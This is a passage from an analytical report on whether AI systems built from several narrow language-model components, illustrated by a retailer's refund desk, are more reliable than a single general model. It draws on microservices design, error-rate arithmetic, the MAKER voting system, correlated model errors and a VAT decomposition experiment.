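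Mason sees the same pattern in software, where monoliths accumulate contradictions and microservices have bugs where the services connect. His evidence for prompts is thin, since he had only one prompt of each type and language models did much of the searching. He acknowledged in October 2026 that he had no record of a human verdict on each of the models' findings. His main analysis also examines the text of the prompts, so it doesn't measure how often the contradictions changed an agent's behavior.

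It is safer to use a model to translate ordinary language into a fixed vocabulary. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* recommends this for software development, using a small formal language whose syntax covers only the concepts and operations of one field. In Domain Language's *LLMs & Software Design*, Evans describes the general problem as a gap between the unpredictable flexibility of language models and the strict types and states of conventional software. The intake model bridges this gap when it fills in its four fields, but the retailer must still define each one in writing.

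### Data, deployment, scaling and ownership

The microservices practice of keeping each service's data private also works well for narrow models. Newman, who strongly advises against shared databases, gives the example of a warehouse that receives complete customer orders, possibly with credit card details, when it needs only the list of items to pack and the delivery address. He would replace the order with a short "pick instruction". The refund desk does much the same when it gives the policy model a structured request instead of the customer's message.

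In a composed system, the nearest equivalent of a shared database is a transcript that every agent reads and adds to. If one agent starts to write longer or vaguer messages, all the others receive them, so a developer who changes one agent has to consider the effect on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because a component model keeps what it learned in training, whereas a service starts with an empty database.

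Separate deployment is more doubtful. The retailer can install a new policy model and leave the other components alone, but Newman's standard is that a team can change one service without having to change anything else. A stable output format doesn't guarantee this for models. A new intake model might fill in the "reason" field with "damaged" where the old one wrote "arrived with a cracked lid", and the policy model might treat the two differently. Gravara and colleagues point out that changing a single model or setting can shift the accuracy, speed and cost of the whole system. So the retailer can deploy a new model separately but should test the whole desk first.

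Models can be scaled separately in much the same way as services. The retailer might run the intake model on many machines during a sale and the payment model on one. This advantage shrinks if all four components call the same base model from the same provider. They may then share a request limit, so a surge in new messages could delay payments for cases that the policy model has already approved. An outage at the provider would also stop all four.

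A shared base model weakens the comparison in other ways too. Two services written by different teams in different programming languages share relatively few faults, whereas two component models built on the same base model are likely to misread the same sentence in the same way. The provider can also change both models with one update.

Ownership probably carries over best. The finance department can maintain the policy model's instructions and the support department the reply model's, each with its own tests. In the conversation *When to Use Microservices (And When Not To!)* (2020), Newman and Fowler discuss why a company would deploy services separately when it could automate the deployment of a monolith. Fowler finds the arguments about data and about coordinating large teams much more convincing than the claim that one small service is easier to deploy, since that service still has to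 work with all the others. The argument about teams applies equally to models, but not to a shop whose refund desk has one developer.

### Failures without an error signal

Any call to another service can fail, so microservice teams design for failure from the start. *Microservices* describes how Netflix deliberately shut down services and even whole data centres during the working day to test whether its applications could cope. The standard defences also help when a call to a component model is slow or fails. They do very little when the model responds normally but gives a wrong answer, such as when the policy model approves a refund for a four-year-old kettle.

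| Defence | What it does | Effect on a wrong "eligible" decision |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Stops waiting after a fixed time | None, because the answer arrived in time |
| Retry | Repeats a failed call | None, because the call didn't fail |
| Circuit breaker | Stops calls to a service after too many failures, then tries again later | None, because it counts the call as a success |
| Compensating transaction | Reverses a completed step | Can reverse the payment once someone notices the mistake |

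Suppose 10 of 1,000 calls to the policy model time out and 150 return the wrong decision in the right format. A circuit breaker that counts only timeouts and error messages measures a 1% failure rate and never trips.

Ordinary services have this problem too. *Who Says Distributed Monoliths are Bad?* (2020) describes the frustration of a developer who decodes a response successfully and finds that it is wrong, and adds that contracts don't cover time or errors. Still, wrong answers from ordinary code are usually easier to deal with. The same input in the same state normally produces the same mistake, so a programmer can reproduce it, correct the code and add a test. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can approve a refund in one run and refuse it in the next. If it makes a mistake on a particular case with probability $p$, independently each time, it will pass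 $n$ tests of that case with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

A model that gets a case wrong 5% of the time will therefore pass ten tests in a row about 60% of the time.

This variation makes retries behave oddly. Suppose each call returns a correct decision with probability $a$, a wrong decision in the right format with probability $b$, and unusable output with probability $c$. If the orchestrator repeats the call until the output is usable, and the attempts are independent, the final decision is wrong with probability

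$$\frac{b}{a+b}.$$

With $a = 0.80$, $b = 0.15$ and $c = 0.05$, this is about 15.8%. Without retries, 15% of decisions would be wrong and another 5% would fail visibly, so staff could deal with those. Retries save staff a lot of work but also turn some visible failures into wrong decisions that nobody notices.

Triggering the circuit breaker on a better signal can partly fix it. Lewis and Fowler recommend monitoring business results, such as orders per minute, as well as the technical state of each service. The retailer could stop automatic refunds if the share of approved requests suddenly rose from 60% to 90%. This would catch a bad update to the policy model, but probably not occasional mistakes made at a steady rate. Catching those would require checking individual decisions.

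Compensating transactions are also less useful when nobody knows that a step went wrong. In a microservice system, they usually run because a later step has failed, for instance when a payment goes through but the shop can't update the order. Even then, they are harder to build than a database transaction that either completes or has no effect, and *Pattern*, a guide to monolithic architecture, lists this difficulty among the reasons to keep parts together. On the refund desk, staff might find a wrong payment weeks later, after the customer has received both the money and a message confirming that she was entitled to it.

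### Distributed monoliths

A *distributed monolith* is a system of several services that developers must deploy together. In his O'Reilly chapter, Newman attributes the problem to poor information hiding and boundaries that cut across business functions, so that a small change in one service breaks another. In his experience, such a system has all the disadvantages of both a distributed system and a monolith, without enough of the benefits of either.

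The refund desk can easily become one. Adding store credit would require changes to all four component models, as the first section noted, and the retailer couldn't safely release the new intake model before the policy model had a rule for store credit. The retailer would have to maintain four prompts and run several model calls for every case, but would still have to release everything at once.

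Newman suggests checking the records each month to see which services each piece of work changed. If several services keep changing together, the team should consider merging them or dividing them differently. The retailer could do the same with its prompts. It could also keep the list of remedies and their definitions in one file, from which the orchestrator builds all four prompts. Adding a remedy would then take fewer edits, but it would still change every component's input, so the retailer would have to retest them all.

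A shared base model can produce the same result even when the boundaries are well chosen. If the provider withdraws the old version, the retailer has to retest every component that uses it, and perhaps rewrite some of the prompts, on the provider's schedule. Using a different base model for each component would spread these updates out, but the retailer would have more models to understand.

*Who Says Distributed Monoliths are Bad?* points out that releasing everything together isn't always bad. If one person keeps four prompts in the same program, releasing them together causes little trouble. The main loss on a small desk would be the delay and expense of extra model calls that bring no benefit.

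### Whether to begin with one model

Microservices require extra work even when they work well. Fowler (2015), in *Microservice Premium*, lists automated deployment, monitoring, handling failures and tolerating temporary inconsistencies between databases. He advises against even considering microservices unless a system is too complex to manage as a monolith. There is no fixed relationship between team size and the number of services. Fowler had seen a team of 60 with 20 services and a team of four with 200.

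Fowler and Lewis had already called it reasonable to start with a monolith, and in *Monolith First* Fowler (2015) extends this advice to developers who expect to need microservices later. Almost all the successful microservice systems he had heard of began as monoliths that grew too big, while almost all those that began as microservices ended up in serious trouble. He argues that a new application may turn out to be useless, so it is better to find out quickly and cheaply. He adds that a working monolith helps developers find the right boundaries between services, which even experienced designers often get wrong at the beginning. Fowler calls his evidence anecdotal and all advice on the matter tentative. The evidence also has a selection problem, since he heard about only some projects and the teams that began with monoliths may have differed in other ways.

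Tilkov (2015) disagrees in *Don't start with a monolith*. In his experience, the parts of a monolith become so entangled that separating them later is extremely hard. They share libraries and data, and they are written on the assumption that a single database transaction can cover several operations. He thinks developers who know the field very well should divide a large system from the start, preferably into parts bigger than typical microservices. He and Fowler agree that a team shouldn't introduce separate services without a good reason.

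Fowler's argument applies quite well to models. At first, a retailer can only guess which parts of the work will be difficult. If it starts with one general model, it can collect real refund cases, see where the model goes wrong and move that part of the work to a separate component. Tilkov's objection has some force, because long prompts also become tangled. Mason found 13 places in the Claude Code prompt where instructions overlapped, often because the same rule appeared two or three times in slightly different words. But reorganising 1,490 lines of English is far less work than taking apart a large program and its database. Most of the effort would go into testing the new prompts, which the retailer would have to do with either approach.

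The exception is access to money. The retailer should have the payment code in place from the first day. This still follows the advice to start with one model, because the payment code isn't a model.

A middle option is the *modular monolith*, a single program whose modules a team can develop independently but deploys together. Newman considers it an excellent choice for many organisations and gives the online shopping company Shopify as an example. Several component models can run inside such a program, each with its own prompt and permissions. The refund desk as described so far could well be a modular monolith, since a plain program calls its components in order and they don't need to run as separate services. This would avoid much of the cost of operating microservices, but not the cost of several model calls.

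### A retailer's chatbot

Microsoft's *Orchestration Patterns for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a large retailer that wanted to split its chatbot, a modular monolith with several specialised agents, into separate services. One model detected what the customer wanted, and the program sent each request to exactly one agent. This worked well for a single chatbot, but other teams couldn't reuse its agents without copying or modifying the application, and the central team that maintained them couldn't keep up with demand.

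Microsoft's engineers and the retailer considered three designs:

- A router would still send each request to one agent, but the agents would run as separate services.
- In a group chat, the agents would share one conversation, and a manager would choose which agent contributes next and when to stop.
- A coordinator would decide which agents to call and in what order, call them in sequence or in parallel, and combine their answers.

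They rejected the router because it couldn't combine several agents on one request. They expected that as more agents joined the group chat, their shared context would make them too dependent on one another, the problem with shared transcripts described above. They chose the coordinator, and planned for separate teams to own agents for areas such as product search, stock and orders. Two of the retailer's teams built coordinators with different software frameworks, each using the one it already knew. The project ended before anyone could compare the frameworks' performance.

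The only test results concern delay. For early smoke tests, which are quick checks that a system basically works, the engineers moved the existing prompts into the new design without optimising them. The new system was noticeably slower even with only two agents, although the coordinator had taken over the work of the separate model that used to detect the customer's intent. Abusive, off-topic and otherwise unsupported requests added further delay. Microsoft gives no figures and doesn't report whether the accuracy of the answers changed.

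The tests also can't separate the effects of the two main changes, because the retailer moved its agents into separate services at the same time as it introduced a coordinator that could use several of them for one request. The engineers attribute a significant part of the delay to planning and orchestration, so putting the agents back into one program would presumably recover only some of the lost time. More careful tests with better prompts were still under way when the engineers published their account in June 2026.

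The retailer accepted the delay mostly for organisational reasons, which fits Fowler's view that separate services help most when many teams have to work on one system. The engineers were exploring remedies, including letting simple questions bypass the full coordination process. The chatbot would then handle those questions much as the original router did.

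## Why narrow scope might make a system more reliable

The retailer in Microsoft's account separated its agents mostly so that several teams could work on them, and nobody reported whether the answers got better. Developers who expect better answers from restricted models rely on some combination of five premises:

1. Models do a narrow task more accurately than a broad one.
2. Developers can specify and test a narrow task more fully.
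3. Checks at the boundaries catch mistakes before they spread.
4. The system can repair a caught mistake locally, without starting the whole job again.
5. The components' mistakes are independent enough for one component to catch or outvote another's.

The premises don't all have to hold equally well. If models were almost perfect at narrow tasks, for instance, there would be little left to catch. But together they have to make up for a disadvantage of dividing work, which is that every step is another chance to fail. If step $i$ of $n$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ and the steps fail independently, the whole job succeeds with probability

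$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i.$$

Five independent steps that each succeed 97% of the time will all succeed with probability $0.97^5 \approx 0.859$. A general model that got 90% of complete cases right would be more reliable than a system built from those five steps.

The formula is somewhat pessimistic because it treats any wrong step as a total failure. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) includes a similar formula for information that agents pass to each other and acknowledges that the formula is too harsh, since one wrong fact in a long context usually does little damage. On the refund desk, a badly worded "reason" field might not change the decision, but a wrong amount always matters.

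### Accuracy on a narrow task

The best direct evidence that models do better on small pieces of work comes from two puzzles used in *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026). In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of $n$ coloured pieces swap places along a line by sliding and jumping, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. The prompts explained the best strategy and the models had no tools, so the experiments tested only whether a model could carry out a plan it had been given.

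Pushkin and Abbé compared three ways of using the same model to solve puzzles. In the first, the model wrote the whole solution in one response. In the second, it made as many moves as it estimated it could, and a fresh call continued from the new position. In the third, each call received only the current position and made one move. One move per call generally worked best, although GPT-5.2 did better with the second method on the harder puzzles. The second method also keeps the context short, so the benefit of single moves apparently came from isolating each move and not just from the shorter context.

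A model that does the whole job in one response also works through a chain of steps, without visible boundaries between them. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), models had to list the first moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. The disks had random labels, so a memorised solution wouldn't help, and the prompt contained an explicit algorithm. Accuracy fell with length as it would if small random errors were accumulating, with no sudden collapse in reasoning. It would therefore be unfair to apply the product formula only to the composed system, since the general model's 90% already includes the failures of its hidden steps.

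Narrowing the task can also remove context the model needs. At one position in a Checkers Jumping puzzle with $n = 15$, GPT-5.2 chose the right move and wrote the right result only half the time. When it started two moves earlier and worked up to the same position, it got that move right every time. The policy model on the refund desk could have the same problem with a request that makes sense only alongside the customer's original message.

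Evidence from specialised models, such as Zhou and colleagues' tool selectors, is harder to interpret because the benefit of a narrow task can't be separated from the benefit of extra training.

### Specifying and testing the parts

Suppose the structured request on the refund desk has 20 product categories, 10 reasons, three remedies and five ranges for the age of the purchase. That makes 3,000 combinations. Staff could write down the right decision for each one, and the retailer could test the policy model on all of them several times. It couldn't test every possible input to a general model that reads whatever customers write. Nowaczyk argues that clear responsibilities also make faults easier to diagnose and upgrades safer, because a developer can strengthen a verifier without disturbing the planner. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements to support it.

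The advantage mostly disappears if the inputs are too varied to list. The retailer then has to test a random sample, and if a component passes $n$ tests without a mistake, the retailer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below $\varepsilon$ when

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad n \ge \frac{3}{\varepsilon}.$$

About 300 complete cases would be enough to show that the desk makes mistakes less than 1% of the time. To show the same by testing five components separately, the retailer would need to show that each one's error rate is below about 0.2%, which takes 1,500 tests per component and 7,500 in total. Component tests are often cheaper to run and show which part is at fault, but they are a much less efficient way to establish the desk's reliability than testing complete cases.

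A system built from good components can also perform worse than expected from their individual scores. Pushkin and Abbé cite earlier research on a "compositionality gap", in which models complete a composed task less often than the product of their success rates on its subtasks. The gap persists in larger models. On the refund desk, one reason might be that staff wrote tidy requests to test the policy model, while the real requests come from the intake model with oddly worded fields.

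### Catching and repairing mistakes

Suppose the checks at a boundary detect a share $d$ of a component's mistakes, and the system correctly repairs a share $r$ of those it detects. It then fixes a share $q = dr$ of all the component's mistakes, and the accuracy of the step rises from $p$ to

$$p + (1-p)q.$$

With $p = 0.97$ and $q = 0.8$, each step becomes 99.4% accurate and the five-step chain succeeds with probability $0.994^5 \approx 0.970$. The desk would need to catch and repair about 30% of all mistakes for the chain to match the general model, which gets 90% of cases right, and 93% for the chain to reach 99%.

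The value of $q$ depends heavily on the kind of mistake. The payment code always catches a refund larger than the original payment but misses the earlier mix-up between the kettle and the toaster. For undetectable mistakes $q$ is zero, so the checks leave the chain at 0.859. Santos (2026) found in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* that systems of every design coped with timeouts, but that one false record in a valid format hurt all of them, and the most divided ones worst.

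Checks work best when verifying an answer is much easier than producing it. Ordinary code can compare the purchase date with the return period and reject the four-year-old kettle every time. But a retailer that has written that code hardly needs a model to decide whether the purchase is recent enough. The model is more useful for questions such as whether a cracked lid counts as delivery damage, where the only available checker may be a member of staff or another language model.

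A checker can also do harm by rejecting correct answers. Let $h$ be the share of correct answers that the checking and repair process turns into wrong ones. The accuracy of the step becomes

$$p(1-h) + (1-p)q.$$

At 97% accuracy, correct answers are about 32 times as common as mistakes, so even a small $h$ matters. With $q = 0.8$, a reviewer that spoils 2.5% of the correct answers cancels the benefit. The retailer should therefore measure both effects. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) describes a good way to do this by running each query twice under matched conditions, once with a critic that can order a retry and once without.

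The simplest repair is to call the component again until an answer passes the check. If the check never rejects a correct answer, the retry formula from the previous section gives an accuracy of 99.4% for $p = 0.97$ and $d = 0.8$, practically the same as before. But a model that misreads a case the same way every time will fail the check on every attempt. Retrying also doesn't help if the component lacks the information it needs. If the intake model dropped the customer's offer to accept half the price, the policy model can't recover it.

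Nowaczyk's main example includes a more cautious kind of repair. An agent investigates an overheating alert from a vehicle, suspects that fast charging has unbalanced the battery cells, and tests this in a simulation before it proposes any action. If data are missing or the evidence conflicts, a supervising component takes no action and alerts a person. Nowaczyk therefore describes reliability as keeping failures within bounds, not as avoiding all of them. The refund desk does something similar when the policy model returns "refer". These referrals could make $r$ quite high, but the retailer has to pay staff to handle them.

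Theories of repair in networks of agents often concern failures that are easier to repair. The model in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), for example, covers missing messages but not general debate between language models, where a message can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

### Which mistakes need to be independent

The product formula assumes that the five steps fail independently, which gives the refund desk a success rate of 85.9%. That is close to the lowest possible rate, 85%, which would occur if no two steps ever failed on the same case. The desk would do better if the steps tended to fail on the same cases, and if all five failed on exactly the same 3%, it would succeed 97% of the time.

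A check is more useful when its errors are independent of those in the answer. If a reviewer misreads the same sentences as the policy model, it will approve the wrong decisions that result. Voting has the same weakness, because extra votes help only if they don't repeat the first mistake.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that depends on all five premises. MAKER solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The reasoning models that others had tested on the puzzle usually managed five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

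Each model call in MAKER makes one move. It receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the resulting position. Code then passes both to the next call. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place.

Several calls attempt each move independently, and the system accepts the first answer to get $k$ votes ahead of every other answer. To find out how often this picks the right one, suppose each vote is correct with probability $p$ and that all the wrong votes are for the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer winning. It contains some number $w$ of wrong votes and $w + k$ correct ones, so its probability is

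$$p^{w+k}(1-p)^{w}.$$

Now swap every vote in the sequence. The wrong answer wins instead, and the probability is

$$p^{w}(1-p)^{w+k}.$$

The first probability is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times the second, whatever $w$ is. Every way for the correct answer to win pairs up with a way for the wrong one to win, so the correct answer wins $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as often overall. One of them must eventually win, so the probability of a correct decision is

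$$p_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k},$$

and the probability of getting all $s$ steps right is $p_{\text{step}}^{\,s}$.

If $p = 0.99$, then $(1-p)/p = 1/99$. A lead of three votes gives about one wrong decision in $99^3 \approx 970{,}000$ steps. Over 1,048,575 steps, that averages 1.08 wrong decisions, and the probability of none is $e^{-1.08} \approx 0.34$. Requiring a lead of four votes makes wrong decisions about 99 times rarer.

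| Required lead | Wrong decisions per step | Average votes per step | Probability of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.0 | Practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 2.0 | Practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 3.1 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 5.1 | 0.9999 |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99% accuracy, a task a thousand times longer would need one or two more votes per step.

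Keeping the pieces small also reduces the cost of voting. If each call made $m$ moves, a vote would be correct only if all $m$ were right, which happens with probability $p^m$, and wrong answers would rarely match. Under Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the total cost rises in proportion to $1/p^{m-1}$. At 99% accuracy, calls of 100 moves would cost 2.7 times as much as single moves, and calls of 1,000 moves about 23,000 times as much. These figures assume that a model is equally accurate per move in long and short calls.

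MAKER also discards suspicious answers before they count as votes. It rejects any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, as well as any position that doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that when a model's reasoning goes wrong, its responses also tend to be long and badly formatted. The error rate was around 0.1% for short responses but about 10% for those longer than roughly 700 tokens.

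Meyerson and colleagues chose the model by testing several on a sample of the moves. GPT-4.1-nano cost less per token than GPT-4.1-mini, but it got 36% of moves wrong. They estimated that it would need a lead of 29 votes and cost about $41,900. GPT-4.1-mini got 0.22% wrong and would need a lead of three, for a projected cost of about $3,500. They used GPT-4.1-mini and solved the puzzle without a wrong move.

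The result is impressive, but it comes from one run of one puzzle, and the prompt contained a complete procedure for solving it. A short program could solve the puzzle without any model. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and explain that they wanted to test long execution separately from planning. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a post by Cognizant, whose laboratory led the research, likewise describes MAKER as carrying out a known plan and names planning as the next step. In a preliminary experiment, models also had to divide the problem themselves and vote on how to do it. With enough votes, this system got every five-digit multiplication right and about 95% of six-digit ones.

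The voting rule also requires answers to match exactly. This would suit the policy model, which has three possible outputs, but two good letters from the reply model would almost never be identical. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge whether two answers are equivalent, although that model would make mistakes too.

The steps were also unusually uniform, yet a few were much harder than the rest. Before the full run, the researchers tested GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves, and it got no move wrong both times. With about 22 mistakes in each run, independent mistakes would coincide on only 0.05 moves on average, so this test could rule out only a strong correlation. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong much more often than they would have been if the mistakes were independent, at least before the system discarded suspicious answers. Using a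 program that repaired badly formatted answers made this worse, because it kept votes from confused responses.

One move, number 10,241, needed 18 votes. The sample of 10,000 covered about 1% of the moves and would probably have missed it. In the published examples of wrong answers, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and so picked an illegal move. Two wrong answers contained this same illegal move and differed only in how the resulting position was written. This split the wrong votes, which may have helped the correct answer win.

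### When the votes agree on the wrong answer

The voting formula works only if the model is right more than half the time. If $p = 0.4$ and the wrong votes all agree, a lead of three picks the correct answer 23% of the time and a lead of ten less than 2% of the time, so requiring a larger lead makes the result worse. A single step like this will cause almost every run to fail, even if the model does well on the others.

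Pushkin and Abbé found such steps in Checkers Jumping. As in MAKER, they asked for one move per call and required a lead of three votes, but they didn't discard suspicious answers. The o4-mini model solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with $n = 11$, 16% with $n = 12$, which takes only 168 moves, and none with $n = 13$. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, its error rate was at most 8% on every move, but in the larger checkers puzzles it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. With voting, GPT-5.2 never solved the checkers puzzle for $n = 15$ but solved the longer one for $n = 16$ in 96% of runs.

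On the hardest moves, o4-mini usually lost a piece from a long row of identical ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that MAKER's method of discarding answers would solve the general problem, since a model can be confidently wrong in a short, tidy response. But a line of code that counted the pieces would probably help a lot with these particular mistakes, because it would remove the wrong votes and let the correct minority win. MAKER already counts its disks this way, but counting can't check a decision such as whether a customer deserves a refund.

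The researchers' solution makes each call less narrow. Whenever the votes on a move disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before it, and the system combines these predictions. This raised o4-mini's success rate from 16% to 56% for $n = 12$ and from zero to 76% for $n = 13$, but it used more than four times as many tokens as ordinary voting. Because the system looks ahead only after a disagreement, it still accepts a mistake that all the first votes share. On the largest GPT-5.2 puzzle, this happened so often that the researchers had to take 70 votes for each move.

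The hard moves were largely different for different models, which suggests that a mixture of models could outvote any one model's mistakes. Software engineers once had similar hopes for programs written by separate teams. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), using 27 versions of one program that students at two universities had written independently from the same specification. Across a million test inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, evidently because programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult even when they work separately.

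Language models have more in common than those students did, since they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. The figure was 97% for two related Llama models. It was 99.87% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, and both were wrong on about 22% of all the questions. More accurate models were also more likely to share their mistakes, so they may not be better at reviewing each other's work, although they make fewer mistakes to begin with.

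An earlier experiment, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong, out of more than 12,000 in a difficult multiple-choice exam. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others, 36 did. Some of the 160 questions may have a faulty answer key, and agreement is more likely when there are only a few wrong options to choose from. Neither explanation seems enough to explain why dozens of models made nearly identical mistakes.

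*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the effect on voting. When models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but that answer didn't always win the vote. Weaker models may also have lowered the vote's score, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole gap with the best model.

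Pushkin and Abbé's results on checkers don't necessarily contradict these exam results. Losing count of identical pieces is a processing slip and may depend on the details of a particular model. A legal error could come from a misleading passage in every model's training data, or from a wrong answer that sounds right. Mistakes about refund eligibility are probably a mixture of both kinds, and using different base models would help more with slips than with errors the models share.

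To estimate how much a second opinion would help, the retailer needs to know how many mistakes the models share. Suppose three policy models are each wrong in 10% of cases and the retailer follows the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases. If half of each model's mistakes are shared by all three and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong in 5.8%. Adding more models of the same kind can't bring this below 5%, because they would make the shared mistakes too. A check based on different information, such as the courier's record of damaged parcels, might bring it below 5% by catching some of those mistakes.

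## How finely to divide the work

The retailer could run the refund desk on one model, four or a dozen. In June 2025, two AI companies gave developers almost opposite advice about such choices. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* made a case for several agents. Yan (2025) of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, advised against them in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*.

### Research agents and coding agents

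In Anthropic's system, a lead agent plans a search and starts several specialised sub-agents that look for information in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents in parallel*. The system outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, according to ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude*. This is presumably a relative improvement.

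To achieve this improvement, the multi-agent system used 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats, according to the Anthropic passage quoted in Arize's *Evaluating the Hype*. Single agents used about four times as many tokens as chats, so the multi-agent system used a little under four times as many as a single agent, not 15 times as many, as people sometimes say. ZenML also reports that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of the advantage may have come from doing more searching and reading. A single agent might not have made good use of the extra tokens, though, because everything it reads has to fit in one context window, while each sub-agent has its own.

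Yan argues from two principles, that agents should share context and that actions carry implicit decisions. Biweekly Engineering's *The Case Against Multi-Agents* retells his example, in which one agent makes the background for a copy of the game Flappy Bird and another makes the bird. The result might be a cartoon landscape with a photorealistic bird, because each agent has to choose a style without access to the other's choice.

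jxnl.co's *Why Cognition Does Not Use Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends giving every sub-agent the full history, but says this doesn't solve the problem for agents that work at the same time, because they still can't see each other's new decisions. Sharing the full history also conflicts with restricting what each model sees, since the refund desk's policy model would then receive the customer's message.

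The two companies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they build different things. Plushcap's *How and when to build multi-agent systems*, a summary of a post by the software company LangChain, points out that reading is easier to do in parallel than writing. Two agents can read different documents without interfering with each other, but two agents editing the same program can easily make incompatible changes. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* likewise says Anthropic's design is less effective for interdependent work such as coding.

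Opinions on multi-agent systems have also changed. Willison (2025) had been sceptical of them until he read Anthropic's account. Floyd's *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* quotes a passage in which Yan judged such systems fragile but limited that verdict to 2025. According to *AI agents*, eChai Ventures' guide for company founders, Cognition's 2026 follow-up accepts extra agents for research or review as long as only one agent writes.

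Neither company's experience isolates the effect of dividing the work. Anthropic's two systems differed in their models and token use as well as in the number of agents, and Yan argues from experience. Santos complains that many prominent comparisons change the software framework, model, tools and task at once.

### Five tax decisions

Santos designed his experiment on value added tax (VAT) to vary almost nothing except the scope of each model. VAT is a sales tax. When a business sells to a business in another EU country, the customer sometimes has to account for the tax instead of the supplier, an arrangement called *reverse charge*. For each invoice, the system had to make five decisions:

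1. Classify each item.
2. Determine which country's rules apply.
3. Look up the tax rate.
4. Check whether the item is exempt.
5. Decide who owes the tax, and how much.

Santos assigned these decisions to one, two, three or five component models, which he calls workers. All of them used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, with the same tools, output formats and automatic checks. The orchestrator was ordinary code that called the workers in order and could retry a rejected decision up to three times.

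For comparison, a single agent without an orchestrator made all five decisions and returned them together. If a check failed, the agent had to redo the whole answer. This differs slightly from the one-worker design, where the orchestrator tracked and repaired each decision separately.

Each design processed 40 invoices five times, for 200 runs. A run counted as correct only if the final tax treatment was right in every respect.

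| Design | How the decisions were grouped | Correct | Tokens per invoice | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | All together | 75.5% | 11,899 | 11.8 s |
| One worker | All together | 72.0% | 11,317 | 12.1 s |
| Two workers | 1 and 2; 3, 4 and 5 | 83.0% | 14,590 | 15.8 s |
| Three workers | 1; 2; 3, 4 and 5 | 83.0% | 13,591 | 16.7 s |
| Five workers | Each separate | 77.0% | 15,845 | 18.4 s |

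The two intermediate designs did best, but the experiment is too small to establish that they are better. Before seeing any results, Santos decided to accept an intermediate optimum only if at least one of these designs clearly beat both extremes. The two-worker design beat the one-worker design by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 21) and the five-worker design by 6 points (−0.5 to 12.5, which narrowly includes zero). None of his four main comparisons was statistically significant after he corrected for testing several at once.

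Where the mistakes occurred is more informative than the totals. Santos recorded the first wrong decision in every incorrect run, and it was never the classification or the exemption.

| First wrong decision | Single agent | One worker | Two workers | Three workers | Five workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 30 | 23 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Rate | 0 | 0 | 15 | 10 | 1 |
| Who owes the tax, and how much | 19 | 33 | 19 | 17 | 39 |
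| Total incorrect runs | 49 | 56 | 34 | 34 | 46 |

Splitting one worker into two, between the country and the rate, eliminated all 23 country mistakes and 14 mistakes in the final decision. It added 15 rate mistakes, for a net reduction of 22 incorrect runs. Separating the classification from the country as well changed the kinds of mistake but not their number. Splitting up the last three decisions then prevented 10 mistakes in earlier decisions but added 22 in the final one. The last worker had the items and all the earlier records, so it apparently had trouble combining conclusions it hadn't reached itself.

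The five-worker design fell behind mainly on sales between businesses in different countries, where reverse charge applies. It was right 62% of the time on these invoices, compared with 88% for two workers and 92% for three. On the other three kinds of invoice, five workers averaged 82%, about the same as two workers (81%) and three (80%). The evidence against the finest division therefore comes from the ten reverse-charge invoices. The one-worker design was the most accurate on simple domestic sales, at 96%, so dividing the work may well have reduced accuracy on the easiest cases.

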